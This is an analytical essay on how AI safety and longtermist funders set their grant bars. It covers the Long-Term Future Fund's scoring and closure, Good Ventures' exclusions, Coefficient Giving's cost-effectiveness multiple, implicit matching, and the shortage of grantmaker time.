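Dividing 2.9 by 2.5 gives 1.16, but a donor can't infer anything about impact from that ratio. A ratio of two scores is meaningful only if the scale has a true zero and equal steps, as weight does. The fund's scale nominally has a zero, but a manager who gives +1 to a project that may be slightly harmful isn't treating zero as the point of no impact. Nobody tried to make the step from 2 to 3 represent as much extra good as the step from 3 to 4.

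The managers generally scored an application by how likely it was to deserve funding, not by its expected impact per dollar. If a project was clearly good enough, they had little reason to decide whether it deserved a 4 or a 5. The scores are therefore precise only near the threshold. Managers who score this way may also give the same project a lower score when money is tight, which would make even thresholds from different years hard to compare.

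The LTFF's budgets allow a rough estimate of how much stricter its bar became when the threshold rose from 2.0 to 2.5. If the fund's returns were logarithmic, as Open Philanthropy assumes by default, cutting six-month spending from $7.5 million to $5 million would make the marginal grant 1.5 times as good, so the bar would have become 50% stricter. The 2.9 threshold corresponds to a budget between $1 million and $5 million, so that bar could be anywhere from barely stricter than the 2.5 bar to five times as strict. However, Open Philanthropy applies the logarithmic assumption to whole fields, and it may not fit one small fund.

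The scores can't be converted into a price per basis point either. The calculation that produced the range of $34 million to $340 million needed Ben Todd's guess about how the fund compared with global health charities.

Outside reviewers also found the fund's marginal grants hard to compare with other funds'. Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities, examined the LTFF and a similar fund run by Longview. *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* concluded that the LTFF had strong applicants and a good basic process for choosing among them, but that its managers needed to record more and better reasoning for their grants. The reviewers found no clear reason to prefer either fund for a donor's next dollar, and split their own fund's money equally between the two.

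### Near misses in 2023 and 2024

In August 2023 the managers didn't know how much they would raise, so they had to describe five possible margins. By November they had a much better idea of their budget and could describe one. Parikh and Zhang published ten more fictional grants, each based on one to three applications that the fund had narrowly rejected in the previous three months because it lacked the money.

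One rejected application asked for $50,000 for a software engineer with seven years at prominent tech companies to move into AI safety on half his old salary. Another asked for $25,000 for a former academic to study how Australia could cope with a nuclear war in the northern hemisphere. A British fellow at a Washington think tank wanted $10,000, mostly for an immigration lawyer, because most US government jobs in national security require a green card. Parikh stressed that these were among the best applications the fund had turned down and that the average rejected application was worse.

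The fund published another list in November 2024, with nine examples of applications it had narrowly rejected or narrowly accepted over six months. They included $105,000 to develop security standards for companies that make DNA to order, $25,000 for an expert in international law to finish a book on governing AI, and $6,000 for someone with a full-time job to spend weekends replacing parts of a language model with readable code.

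The 2023 list contains only grants just below the line, like D in the worked example, so a donor could read it as describing what more money would fund. The 2024 list adds grants just above the line, like C, but doesn't show which grants are above and which are below. One reader wrote that they really missed knowing which had passed. The managers say extra donations would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality.

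The applicants in the 2024 list generally seem more accomplished. The DNA specialist, for instance, had already advised major manufacturers and government agencies. The bar may have risen, but the difference could also reflect a stronger pool of applicants or a different way of writing up the examples. Neither list included a threshold score.

Readers of both lists asked whether applicants could get over the bar by accepting less money. A project that can do the same work on 80% of its budget becomes 25% more cost-effective, which could easily lift a near miss over the bar. The fund made lower offers fairly regularly, but many applicants had other options, and a 20% cut often made the grant unattractive to them.

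#### Do the lists put people off?

Parikh worried that publishing the rejected examples would discourage promising applicants, but on balance he preferred to be open. One reader suggested showing grants just above the bar instead, since a funder should least want to discourage people near it. The reply was that those grants looked much like the rejected ones, because quality no longer dropped sharply at the bar. One commenter wrote that most people judge their own chances badly. Another advised people to usually just apply, because a rejected applicant generally loses only some time and motivation. A fund manager agreed that applicants shouldn't hold back to save the fund time, since more applications led to better grants.

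After the August list, one commenter wrote that he was now somewhat more inclined to think that funding him was a bad idea, and that perhaps he should earn money and donate it instead. But he couldn't have learned much about his own chances from such short descriptions, because they leave out most of what the managers know about each applicant and how well the project suits them, both of which strongly affect the decision. For the same reason, Zhang and Parikh advised people not to rewrite their proposals to resemble those in the top tiers.

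### Letting the bar move with donations

The fund spread its spending over months but generally not over years. If it received a lot of money in August, it might save some for September and October. In an exceptionally good year, it would look for more applicants and lower the threshold, and in a bad year it would raise the threshold or refer people elsewhere.

Spending money as it comes in can lead the fund to reject better projects than ones it has already funded. Suppose the same applications arrive in each half of the year, and the fund receives $7.5 million in the first half and $2.5 million in the second. If it saves nothing, it pays for communications training in the first half and rejects much better research projects in the second. Saving $2.5 million from the first half would let it keep the threshold at 2.5 all year and fund better projects with the same total.

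Zhang and Parikh had several reasons for not saving the fund's money for later years. The managers weren't experts on how longtermist spending should vary over time, and they thought donors and the wider community should decide that. A donor who expects better opportunities next year can wait to give. Large foundations and individuals can also invest more aggressively than the fund could, so leaving money in its bank account was costly. And donors had complained when funds were slow to pay out. Open Philanthropy, by contrast, plans over decades, and the Patient Philanthropy Fund over centuries.

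If the bar moves with donations, the value of a donation depends on when it arrives. In late August 2023, Parikh guessed that $100 was as useful to the fund as $140 would be three months later, or $350 six months later. The match, which was due to end between those two later dates, explains most of the $350 figure. A matched $100 gave the fund $300, so Parikh was equating $300 in August with $350 in February, a 17% premium for the earlier money.

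Daniel Eth, a guest manager, explained that Parikh estimated the marginal grant in August was about 40% more valuable per dollar than the marginal grant would be a few months later. Parikh expected large donors to respond by then and December donations to come in, and both would lower the bar. This 40% premium over three months is the closest the managers came to expressing a change in the bar as a ratio.

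Tyler Maule, a forum user, found this hard to believe. He argued that if money was worth so much more in August, somebody should be borrowing. He offered to donate immediately if the fund would give 120% of the sum to EA Funds' animal welfare fund in December. Zhang thanked him and said he might accept if other donors didn't come forward.

Maule also asked why the fund couldn't pay half of each grant immediately and the rest when more money arrived. One reply was that researchers on three-month grants would spend much of their time looking for jobs, and some would leave for universities or companies. Funding a graduate student for part of a semester might not even be possible. Maule still preferred supporting 14 researchers imperfectly to supporting 10 with all the money up front. By Parikh's figures, that preference is right if splitting the grants reduces each project's value by less than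 about 29%.

Parikh called the numbers a gut impression. If they were even roughly right, though, the fund lost considerable impact that year by refusing to save, and it relied on donors to notice the shortage and respond.

### The fund's last years

The LTFF never became the large independent funder its managers had hoped for in 2023. Parikh, Robinson and Howie (2025) announced in *EA Funds and CEA are merging* that EA Funds would rejoin the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), with a target date of 1 July 2025. By mid-2026, an outside estimate put the LTFF's grantmaking at about $3 million a year, a third of what it had granted in the year to March 2023. The fund was in transition, and applicants could expect delays.

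On 11 August 2026, Parikh announced that the fund would close. He mentioned the legal work as well as competition from other grantmakers. Some of the grants he was most excited about went to individuals, for-profit companies, or work close to politics, and these created disproportionate legal or reputational risk for CEA. Over time, he adjusted what he would consider to what CEA could handle. A project could therefore be turned down for reasons unrelated to its likely impact, and a donor who knew only the score threshold could not have known this.

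The announcement doesn't mention a numerical threshold. Parikh explained that the new team wouldn't keep the LTFF's name because he thought the fund's record mostly reflected the judgment of particular people, and he wanted donors to judge the new team on its own results. The same must be true of the scores, since a 2.9 from different managers could mean something else. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* explains that the organization, which had recommended the LTFF since 2023, likewise decided that it couldn't apply its old evaluation to the successor.

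The managers planned a final round of grants for late 2026, mostly through Lightcone Commons, a funding platform that Habryka had just started. The platform uses the Survival and Flourishing Fund's S-Process, which has no fixed threshold. If several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to how much each is giving away. The first round was to distribute $15 million to $25 million from donors including Tallinn and Moskovitz, so the fund's contribution of up to $2.8 million would be a small part of it. The LTFF's managers imported almost all the applications they had permission to share.

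The LTFF's successor, the Transformative AI Fund, started with about $1 million and a full-time head, Lowe Lundin. It will typically make grants below $150,000 and rarely above $300,000, according to EA Funds, and will take applications at any time, as the LTFF did. Lundin expects most of its grants to achieve little or nothing and a few big successes to justify the rest. He hasn't published a bar, but he promised quarterly reports with examples of what the fund supported and why, the first by the end of 2026.

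## Why one funder's bar does not settle what others should fund

The Long-Term Future Fund turned down some projects for legal reasons, regardless of how promising they were. Good Ventures has also ruled out whole kinds of work, with far more money at stake. Funders reject both weak projects and projects outside their scope, but other donors should treat the two differently, because an out-of-scope project may be better than anything the funder supported.

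An organization without a grant from a particular funder may still do work that the funder's staff rate highly. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving (2025) published its staff's suggestions for individual donors. Its technical AI safety team recommended METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems complete complex tasks on their own, and praised its research as some of the best in its field. Coefficient Giving noted above the recommendation that METR was not one of its grantees.

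### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In 2024, Good Ventures decided to leave a handful of sub-causes that had received less than 5% of its annual grants, and by default not to enter new ones in the near term. It wrote that the decision did not reflect the value of the grantees' work. The foundation had expanded quickly, each new area took up its leaders' time, and they wanted to concentrate on strategies they felt more committed to. It added that it had made the decision itself, not Open Philanthropy's staff.

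Alexander Berger said Open Philanthropy would now require more of any grant that drew on Good Ventures' limited attention, so he expected other funders' marginal opportunities to look stronger. Under such a rule, a routine grant at $80 million per basis point can pass while an unusual one at $50 million per basis point fails, because the donors would need too much time to understand and defend the unusual one.

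Ben Todd listed the work he thought was missing out. According to Todd (2025), in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*, Good Ventures had recently stopped funding:

- a number of think tanks that lean Republican, including the Foundation for American Innovation;
- "post-alignment" causes, which would matter even if AI systems did what their makers intended, such as digital sentience and the regulation of explosive growth;
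- the rationality community, a network of people interested in better reasoning, including the website LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI);
- outreach to high school students.

He listed other work that it did not fund, or did not fund fully:

- think tanks outside the United States that don't want to appear influenced by an American organization;
- technical safety nonprofits, partly because Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire grantmakers for this area;
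- political campaigns, because foundations can't contribute to them;
- nuclear security, which is less cost-effective than AI work on average;
- organizations below the bar, including most of those in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealized decision-makers.

Only the last two items are clearly about cost-effectiveness. A donor has to disagree with Open Philanthropy about how good most agent foundations work is in order to fund it, but a donor to a political campaign can agree with all of Open Philanthropy's assessments and still find something better than its marginal grant.

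Good Ventures later reversed some of this. By October 2025 it was open to funding work on digital minds again and would consider more right-of-center AI policy groups case by case.

Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in AI governance and policy, warned people not to infer much from a refusal. He said the organization declined the vast majority of the projects it saw, and that most of the explanations he had heard from outsiders for its decisions were wrong. Very often the staff thought a project was good or important but believed someone else should fund it, or had other priorities that quarter. He also said that a grant didn't mean they endorsed everything about the grantee.

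Muehlhauser also gave a reason to doubt that work outside a funder's scope is always short of money. His team had spent years looking for right-of-center groups that could reduce catastrophic risks from AI. Other donors were ready to give such groups millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, but the team had found only a few that seemed above its bar. One critic replied that Open Philanthropy didn't know most of the people who could do this work. If Muehlhauser was right, the area needed founders, and another donor with the same interest would have added little.

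### How large a gap exclusion can create

Todd guessed that the groups on his list had access to about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He also estimated that they faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times higher than other groups in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round, in which he was one of twelve recommenders. He didn't publish a calculation, but if we assume logarithmic returns, as Open Philanthropy usually does, we can work out what would have to be true for the bar to be that much higher.

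Suppose A dollars go to work that Good Ventures will fund and B dollars to work that it won't. The total good done is

a × ln(A) + b × ln(B)

where a and b reflect how much good work there is of each kind. The next dollar does a/A of good in the first group and b/B in the second, so an excluded project at the margin is better by a factor of

(b/a) × (A/B)

If the excluded groups receive the entire 25%, A/B is 3. A factor of 1.5 then means b is half of a, so a donor free to fund anything would give the excluded groups a third of the money. A factor of 3 means they would get half. If they deserved only a quarter, there would be no gap, because outside donors would already be giving them that much.

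A third is a lot, given that the sub-causes Good Ventures left had received less than 5% of its grants. But that 5% is a share of its giving to all causes, and it leaves out work that Good Ventures had never funded. Outside donors also give to groups that Good Ventures supports, which leaves less than 25% for other groups. Todd's range is therefore possible only if the excluded work makes up a substantial part of the field.

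### The claim of 2 to 5 times

In October 2025, shortly before changing its name, Open Philanthropy published a larger estimate in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), writing that it could typically offer outside donors opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. It gave four reasons: Good Ventures' limited scope, grantees' need for varied funders, its own blind spots, and a general shortage of money.

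A general shortage of AI safety funding can't explain why one donor's next dollar would do more good than another's. Coefficient Giving estimates that philanthropists gave about 20 times as much to reduce climate risks in 2023 as they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. If AI safety is badly underfunded, the next dollar does a lot of good whether it comes from an outside donor or Good Ventures. This is a reason for everyone to give more, but it doesn't change how much good one donor's dollar does relative to the other's.

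Blind spots are a good reason to want independent donors, but they don't support the multiple. Open Philanthropy admitted that it had been slow to see that progress in AI was making technical safety research more valuable, and was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been funding some. A donor with different judgment might well find other gaps. But the multiple is claimed for grants that Open Philanthropy itself recommends, which can't include projects it has overlooked.

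Early donors can find groups that later attract much larger grants. Timaeus, a research group, received its first $143,000 in 2023 from Manifund, a platform that gives individual regrantors budgets to spend. Two years later it received $3.5 million from Coefficient Giving, and in 2026 it merged into Resolution, a new organization with a $160 million grant. *When you donate can matter more than where* (2026) credits Timaeus with a fifth of that grant, or $32 million, and divides by the roughly $600,000 Timaeus raised in 2023 to get a 53-fold return. That figure measures how much later funders were willing to pay, not how much more risk the early money averted. The post also picks Timaeus because it did so well, and calls it possibly the best AI safety grant of 2023 by this measure.

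Limited scope does explain a gap, for the reasons already given. So does the need for varied funders, even for projects that Good Ventures would gladly support. Who funds a policy group affects its influence. A right-of-center group benefits from recognizably right-of-center donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones, so a dollar from these donors does more good than the same dollar from someone else. A Californian technology investor who gives to a think tank in Brussels may weaken its influence.

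The claim also compares the grants that Open Philanthropy would recommend with the least cost-effective grants that Good Ventures still makes. In the worked example, the funder with $30 million pays $18 million per basis point on average and $50 million at the margin, so its average grant is 2.8 times as cost-effective as its marginal one. An opportunity that beats Good Ventures' margin by a factor of 2 to 5 may therefore be no better than a typical Good Ventures grant. The margin is still the right comparison for a donor considering a project that Good Ventures would otherwise fund, because Good Ventures would spend the money it saved on its marginal grant. But the first outside donors take the best remaining opportunities, so the multiple should shrink as more donors arrive.

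Open Philanthropy didn't publish a calculation. It was also addressing donors it hoped to advise, those giving at least $250,000 a year. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that the advice is free, but attracting donors had become one of Open Philanthropy's main aims. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna said the organization could expand to serve more donors as she and Moskovitz approached the rate of giving needed to spend down their fortune.

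Still, the people who recommend Good Ventures' marginal grants know those grants best. Todd's range also overlaps with the lower part of theirs, and he published it about nine months earlier, after working on another funder's round. The multiple is best read as the opinion of a well-informed organization with an interest in the answer.

### How an implicit match works

Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source. Suppose a grantee will accept at most half of its budget from Good Ventures, which has reached that limit and would like to give more. Good Ventures can add a dollar only when somebody else does, so each outside dollar leads it to give another, even without a formal match.

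Suppose the grantee can avert risk at $50 million per basis point, and Good Ventures' marginal grant costs $100 million per basis point. An outside donor gives the grantee $10 million, and Good Ventures matches it. The grantee averts 0.4 basis points with the $20 million. But Good Ventures would have averted 0.1 basis points by spending its $10 million elsewhere, so the outside donor's gift has a net effect of 0.3 basis points. That is three times what $10 million achieves at Good Ventures' margin, compared with twice as much if there were no match.

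The arithmetic is the same as for the Long-Term Future Fund's 2:1 match, with one matching dollar instead of two. If a dollar does v of good at the grantee and m at Good Ventures' margin, a matched outside dollar does

v + (v − m) = 2v − m

The second term depends on the limit. If Good Ventures may provide at most a share c of the budget, each outside dollar lets it give up to c/(1 − c) dollars more, which is 50 cents for a limit of one third and $4 for a limit of 80%.

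| Grantee's value per dollar, relative to Good Ventures' margin | Outside dollar without a match | Outside dollar with a 1:1 match |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 |

Grantees 1.5 to 3 times as good as the margin, which is Todd's range, would give exactly the claimed 2 to 5 times. The match is probably a coincidence, because many of the groups Todd had in mind couldn't get Good Ventures' money at all, so outside donations to them wouldn't unlock any of it.

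As the table shows, the match adds nothing if the grantee is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grant, and it does harm if the grantee is running out of useful ways to spend money.

There is also no gain if the limit isn't what keeps Good Ventures from giving more. It may already have given as much as it wanted to, in which case an outside donation would not lead it to add anything. A donor can check by asking Good Ventures' advisers how much more they would recommend if the grantee had the outside money.

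It is harder to know whether someone else would have given the outside dollar. If another donor was about to give the same $10 million, Good Ventures would have added its share anyway. The new gift then only frees the other donor's money for their next-best grant, so its effect depends on what that grant is. Each donor therefore has a reason to wait for the others. *When you donate can matter more than where* calls this "funder chicken" and says it slows fundraising. A commenter on the post suggested that when a large funder supports a project, part of its grant should repay the small funder who took the risk first. The small funder would then have a reason to move early on projects it expected the large one to like.

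Even when a match is real, its impact is easy to count twice. In the example, the outside donor might claim the full 0.4 basis points, while Good Ventures claims 0.2 for its half of the money. Together they would claim 0.6 basis points when the grantee averted 0.4.

### The next $5 million at another fund

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has a different margin. After distributing about $20 million of Jaan Tallinn's money in 2024, it simulated how its recommenders would have allocated another $5 million or $10 million, using the curves they had already drawn for each applicant (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round*, 2024). A year later it repeated the exercise for another $5 million or $15 million (*Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, 2025). The table gives the amounts for six organizations.

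| Organization | 2024, extra $5M | 2024, extra $10M | 2025, extra $5M | 2025, extra $15M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | $320,000 | $640,000 | $90,000 | $290,000 |
| Palisade Research | $250,000 | $410,000 | $40,000 | $460,000 |
| MATS | $220,000 | $440,000 | $90,000 | $220,000 |
| FAR AI | $110,000 | $260,000 | $250,000 | $610,000 |
| METR | $0 | $120,000 | $220,000 | $1,210,000 |
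| SecureBio | $0 | $210,000 | $780,000 | $950,000 |

The best use of extra money depends on how much of it there is. In 2025, SecureBio would have received 16% of the first $5 million but less than 2% of the next $10 million, presumably because the recommenders thought that by then it would have most of the money it could use well. METR's share would have risen from 4% to 10%.

An organization listed at zero may still have been due some money, because SFF published only amounts of at least $100,000 or at least 10% of the applicant's request. The amounts listed for the first $5 million in 2024 add up to $2.9 million, so METR could have been due $60,000 that wasn't listed.

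The recommenders also had little time to think about this margin, so Todd calls the 2024 list not very reliable. Zvi Mowshowitz (2024), a recommender that year, writes in *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round* that he had well over 100 applications to assess. He read most of them once, looked at a few of the linked documents and moved on, because he knew he would run out of money before he ran out of excellent projects.

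He also considered more than how good each applicant was, giving extra weight to groups that other funders would find hard to support. He gave less weight to large grants for METR, although he thought it did great work, because its budget was rapidly outgrowing SFF's and he expected others to recognize its value. METR's zero therefore did not reflect a low opinion of its work, at least on his part. His reasoning is sensible for one funder, but if every funder assumes that METR is someone else's responsibility, it could end up short of money even though they all think highly of it.

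The lists still help donors find projects that just missed out. If Todd is right that SFF's bar was well above Good Ventures' in 2024, a grant to an organization just below SFF's bar could be better than many of the grants just above Good Ventures' bar.

### Whether the multiple still holds in 2026

Coefficient Giving's letter of March 2026 reports that the organization's team for working with outside donors grew from 2 people to 10 in 2025. Neither the letter nor Coefficient Giving's later update, *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), repeats or revises the 2–5 times figure. The update says the organization expects to keep refusing many proposals, "even good ones", to concentrate on its most important bets. Other donors should therefore still find good projects among those it refuses.

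The gap has probably narrowed, though. In the *AI safety funder bulletin*, Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants rise from $400 million in 2025 to an expected $1 billion in 2026, while the other funders' total rises from roughly $150 million to nearly $800 million. Assuming the other funders' money goes to work that Good Ventures won't support, A/B in the logarithmic formula falls from about 2.7 to 1.3. If the balance of good opportunities hasn't changed, a multiple of 2 to 5 falls to about 1 to 2.5.

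This estimate is crude because some of the money Coefficient Giving directs comes from donors other than Good Ventures, and the other funders don't restrict themselves to work that Good Ventures refuses. The other funders also have limits. For example, about a third of the expected outside money comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, and METR takes no money from AI labs.

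## When grantmakers' time is scarcer than money

A funder may also pass over a good project because nobody on its staff has time to evaluate it. In the worked example, the funder knew what every application would achieve, so only money was limited. Real grantmakers have to investigate applications, and if they run out of time before they run out of money, ranking applications by impact per dollar no longer produces the best set of grants.

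### Two grants and 100 hours

Suppose a grantmaker has 100 working hours and can spend them on one large application or on several small ones.

| | Large grant | Small grant |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $10M | $100,000 |
| Basis points averted | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Hours to investigate | 100 | 20 |
| Cost per basis point | $20M | $10M |
| Basis points averted per 100 hours | 0.5 | 0.05 |

The small grant averts twice as much risk per dollar as the large one, but the grantmaker has time for only five like it. Together, those five avert a tenth as much risk as the large grant and leave $9.5 million unspent. To make up the difference, that money would have to avert 0.45 basis points of risk, at about $21 million per basis point, without taking any more staff time.

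If staff time is the only limit and every investigation takes equally long, the forced choice Karnofsky first used in 2023 ranks grants better than impact per dollar does.

Usually both limits matter, because a funder can spend leftover money in later years. Let p be the funder's bar in dollars per basis point and w the value of an hour of staff time in dollars. A grant that costs c dollars, takes h hours and averts b basis points is worth making if

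p × b > c + w × h

If the bar is $50 million per basis point, the large grant is worth $25 million to the funder and costs $10 million, so investigating it gains $15 million, or $150,000 an hour. The small grant gains $400,000 in 20 hours, or $20,000 an hour. If the grantmaker could fill the year with such large grants, w is $150,000. The small grant's full cost is then $3.1 million, or $310 million per basis point, so it fails the bar, though it would easily clear it if only the grant money counted. It would be worth making only if the grantmaker could decide in less than 2 hours and 40 minutes.

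In 2023, Open Philanthropy roughly accounted for grantmakers' limited time by agreeing to fund tier-5 grants only if they didn't take long to investigate.

### How short of time the funders are

Julian Hazell spent two and a half years as a grantmaker on Coefficient Giving's AI governance team. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) spent 20 minutes estimating how many people investigate and recommend AI safety grants, and arrived at the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time staff worldwide. He regularly saw Coefficient Giving reject or delay proposals that plausibly cleared the bar, mostly because nobody had time to evaluate them properly. From old versions of its staff page, he estimated that its program staff had grown by a factor of 2 to 2.5 between the end of 2022 and the end of 2025. His impression was that the money available for AI safety was growing quite a bit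 faster.

In a hiring notice that spring, Coefficient Giving (2026) called people, not funding, its biggest bottleneck, and said each grantmaker was responsible for more than $10 million a year on average. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Muehlhauser (2026) expected a new AI grantmaker to direct over $30 million in the first year, and plausibly over $100 million.

A grantmaker who gives out $30 million over 2,000 working hours averages $15,000 an hour. At that rate, they could spend less than seven hours on a $100,000 request. Some funders mostly avoid requests that small. Longview, for example, rarely considers grants below $200,000, according to Manifund (2025). A commenter on Muehlhauser's post added that a funder's legal risk and administrative costs grow with the number of grants, whatever their size.

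### From $40 million to over $140 million

Jake Mendel, a member of Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team, wrote in *Three things that surprised me about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team made $40 million in grants in 2024 and was on course for more than $140 million in 2025. He wrote that its headcount had tripled. The team thought the distribution of its grants' impact per dollar had stayed about the same, so it was making about three times as many excellent grants and three times as many marginal ones.

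If returns were logarithmic, multiplying spending by 3.5 would make the marginal grant less than a third as good. If the marginal grant was as good as before, either the team had been missing many grants in 2024 that met its standard, or many more had since appeared.

In *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, Alexander Berger (2025) wrote that Open Philanthropy's spending on technical AI safety in 2024, which he put at roughly $50 million, had been too slow. He gave two main reasons. First, Open Philanthropy had struggled to hire qualified senior staff, and a search for an experienced outsider to run the technical grants had failed. Second, it had been disappointed with its earlier technical grants, which added to the blind spot about such research mentioned above.

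If the team was short of staff, the earlier bar may have been right, and the team didn't get to everything above it. If it underrated technical research, it would have turned down or ignored projects that deserved to pass. The field also changed between the two years, so some of the 2025 grants would have been less valuable or impossible in 2024. Low spending is therefore poor evidence of a strict bar, and the figures don't show that Open Philanthropy set its bar too high after FTX collapsed.

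New staff can keep returns from falling because, besides evaluating applications, they bring expertise and help applicants plan larger projects. One of Mendel's colleagues wrote that without him the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability (the study of how models work inside) and in theory, because nobody else knew those areas as well. Mendel also describes a researcher who asked for $10,000 to run an experiment. Mendel encouraged him to plan something larger, and after several conversations gave him and a colleague $1 million. The two later founded Theorem, which works on proving software correct.

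However, the team was judging its own grants in a post meant to attract job applicants, and many of the 2025 grants were too recent to have produced much. One commenter, who had criticized Coefficient Giving and then talked with its staff three times, thought most of its grantmakers lacked strong technical models of the hard parts of alignment. If so, the grantmakers might see no decline in quality while missing better projects.

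### Alexander's five organizations

Muehlhauser argued that each missing hire usually leaves millions of dollars unspent for another year. On 17 May 2026, Scott Alexander, a blogger who sometimes evaluates grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), replied that he could name five organizations that could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell. He believed the money would do good even under Coefficient Giving's assumptions, though he offered the list only as a proof of concept.

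He also pointed out that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) takes on temporary evaluators, who study applicants for a month or two and then direct millions of dollars based on common sense. He argued that if this works, Coefficient Giving should be able to do it too, and that if the job is too hard for temporary evaluators, SFF is doing harm and should stop. SFF had twelve of these evaluators in 2025, and their recommendations came to almost $3 million per evaluator.

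Muehlhauser wouldn't discuss particular groups, but he gave four reasons why an organization that Coefficient Giving rates well might still lack money:

- It wants a wider range of funders, and money from the others is scarcer.
- It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient Giving's bar.
- It has only recently become able to use more, and Coefficient Giving can't check on every grantee every few months.
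- It is in the queue for a renewal or an expansion, and nobody has time to investigate it soon.

He said Coefficient Giving was happy to give generously to many of the same groups as SFF, but that he knew things that made him doubtful about some of them. SFF's evaluators also respond almost entirely to applications. He expected the new hires, at least on his own team, to spend most of their time on strategy and finding founders for new organizations, which takes much longer.

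This resolves Alexander's dilemma. Temporary evaluators can do a good job of assessing established groups that have already applied, even if Coefficient Giving needs full-time staff for the work it wants to do next. Muehlhauser's second reason also explains how $10 million can be useful to an organization without being a good use of Coefficient Giving's money, no matter how many grantmakers Coefficient Giving has.

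But nobody outside Coefficient Giving can tell how much of Alexander's $50 million falls under each reason. More staff would help with the third and fourth reasons but not the second, and the first calls for other donors. Muehlhauser also didn't explain why temporary evaluators couldn't work through the queue of renewals. One reader suggested that Coefficient Giving tell SFF which reason applied to which applicant. Other donors could use the same information, because they should treat a group still waiting for review very differently from one that staff have reviewed and judged below the bar.

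Another commenter doubted that there was a shortage of grantmakers. With roughly 1,400 people working on AI safety and 50 grantmakers, each grantmaker would be responsible for 28 people, or about three organizations of ordinary size. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker, speaking personally, replied that 1,400 was probably too low and that the ratio should instead count everyone who could be working in the field if they had funding.

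### Why not hire more people?

The hiring round that Muehlhauser was advertising drew over 1,500 applications, according to a rejection email that one applicant posted in the comments. Several commenters asked why Coefficient Giving didn't lower its hiring standards. Muehlhauser answered that managers' time was scarce too. Mendel said his team would accept a slightly lower standard than before, but feared lasting damage from lowering it a lot, and conceded that the team might be making the wrong tradeoff. Hazell added that a manager can review a researcher's work before anyone uses it, while a grantmaker's bad judgment is harder to catch.

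Grantmakers' time is thus scarce partly because funders also set a bar for hiring staff. Whether that bar is too high depends on how much good is lost when a job goes unfilled. The funder can still spend the money later, but if a dollar now does as much good as $1.20 next year, holding back $30 million for a year is as bad as losing $6 million of next year's budget. That is a lot to lose by leaving one job unfilled, and the loss grows if next year's staff are just as busy.

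### Spending fewer hours on each grant

In 2026 Coefficient Giving shortened its investigations and removed steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

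Coefficient Giving's grants have also grown. Most of its grants above $20 million to reduce catastrophic risks date from 2026. This is what one would expect from a funder short of time, though a larger budget would have the same effect. Longer grants save time too. Coefficient Giving renewed its support for Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, with $68 million over three years, so it may not need to investigate another renewal until that period ends.

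Halving the time per grant lets the same staff make twice as many grants. If there are enough applicants, this does more good as long as the average gain per grant, beyond what the money would otherwise achieve, falls by less than half. Skipping steps for grants that are clearly above the bar loses little, because more investigation would rarely change the decision. Skipping them is riskier when a project might do harm. Hazell's impression was that AI safety funders were already demanding less rigorous investigations than a year earlier.

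When the Long-Term Future Fund closed, its management argued that evaluator hours weren't the largest obstacle to spending billions of dollars well, and that the AI safety community more urgently needed to get better at noticing underrated considerations and acting on them. Calebp's colleagues at the fund had relied on part-time managers partly because full-time grantmaking wasn't, in their view, a good way to develop that insight, though dedicated staff did help with processing many small grants.

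### Founding organizations

Coefficient Giving is also spending more time creating organizations that it thinks should exist. Staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help the new group get started. Muehlhauser says this takes far more staff time per dollar than answering applications or renewing grants, and his team closed an open call for proposals to free up time for it. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is a public call for founders that uses talent scouts and pays a bounty for successful referrals.

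Small grants to new organizations can make sense even for a funder that is short of time, if those organizations are much better than the existing applicants or can later use large sums that take little time to approve. In 2019, Open Philanthropy made its first grant to the program that became MATS, giving $250,000 to what was then a side project by some students. The first cohort had five fellows, and MATS now trains around 100 people at a time. As EA Funds observes, large grants to established organizations depend on the small ones that got them started. A funder that ranked each year's grants strictly by their immediate impact per hour of grantmakers' time would skip the small grants and later have fewer large ones to make.

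Some readers of Muehlhauser's post wanted more evidence that funders are good at persuading people to start organizations. One reader, who had done some incubator work, had found that starting one organization was usually more effective than persuading others to start two, because a vision is hard to pass on and talented people are usually busy with something as good. Muehlhauser reported strong success so far, much of it with founders from outside his team's immediate networks, but he didn't list the organizations or compare the results with what his team would have achieved by spending the same hours on applications.

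### Regranting

A funder can also leave the decisions to regrantors, outsiders with their own budgets, as the FTX Future Fund did. Manifund has run a regranting program for AI safety every year since 2023. It makes one person, rather than a committee, responsible for each budget, which reduces overhead and speeds up decisions. In 2025, its 13 regrantors gave away $2 million.

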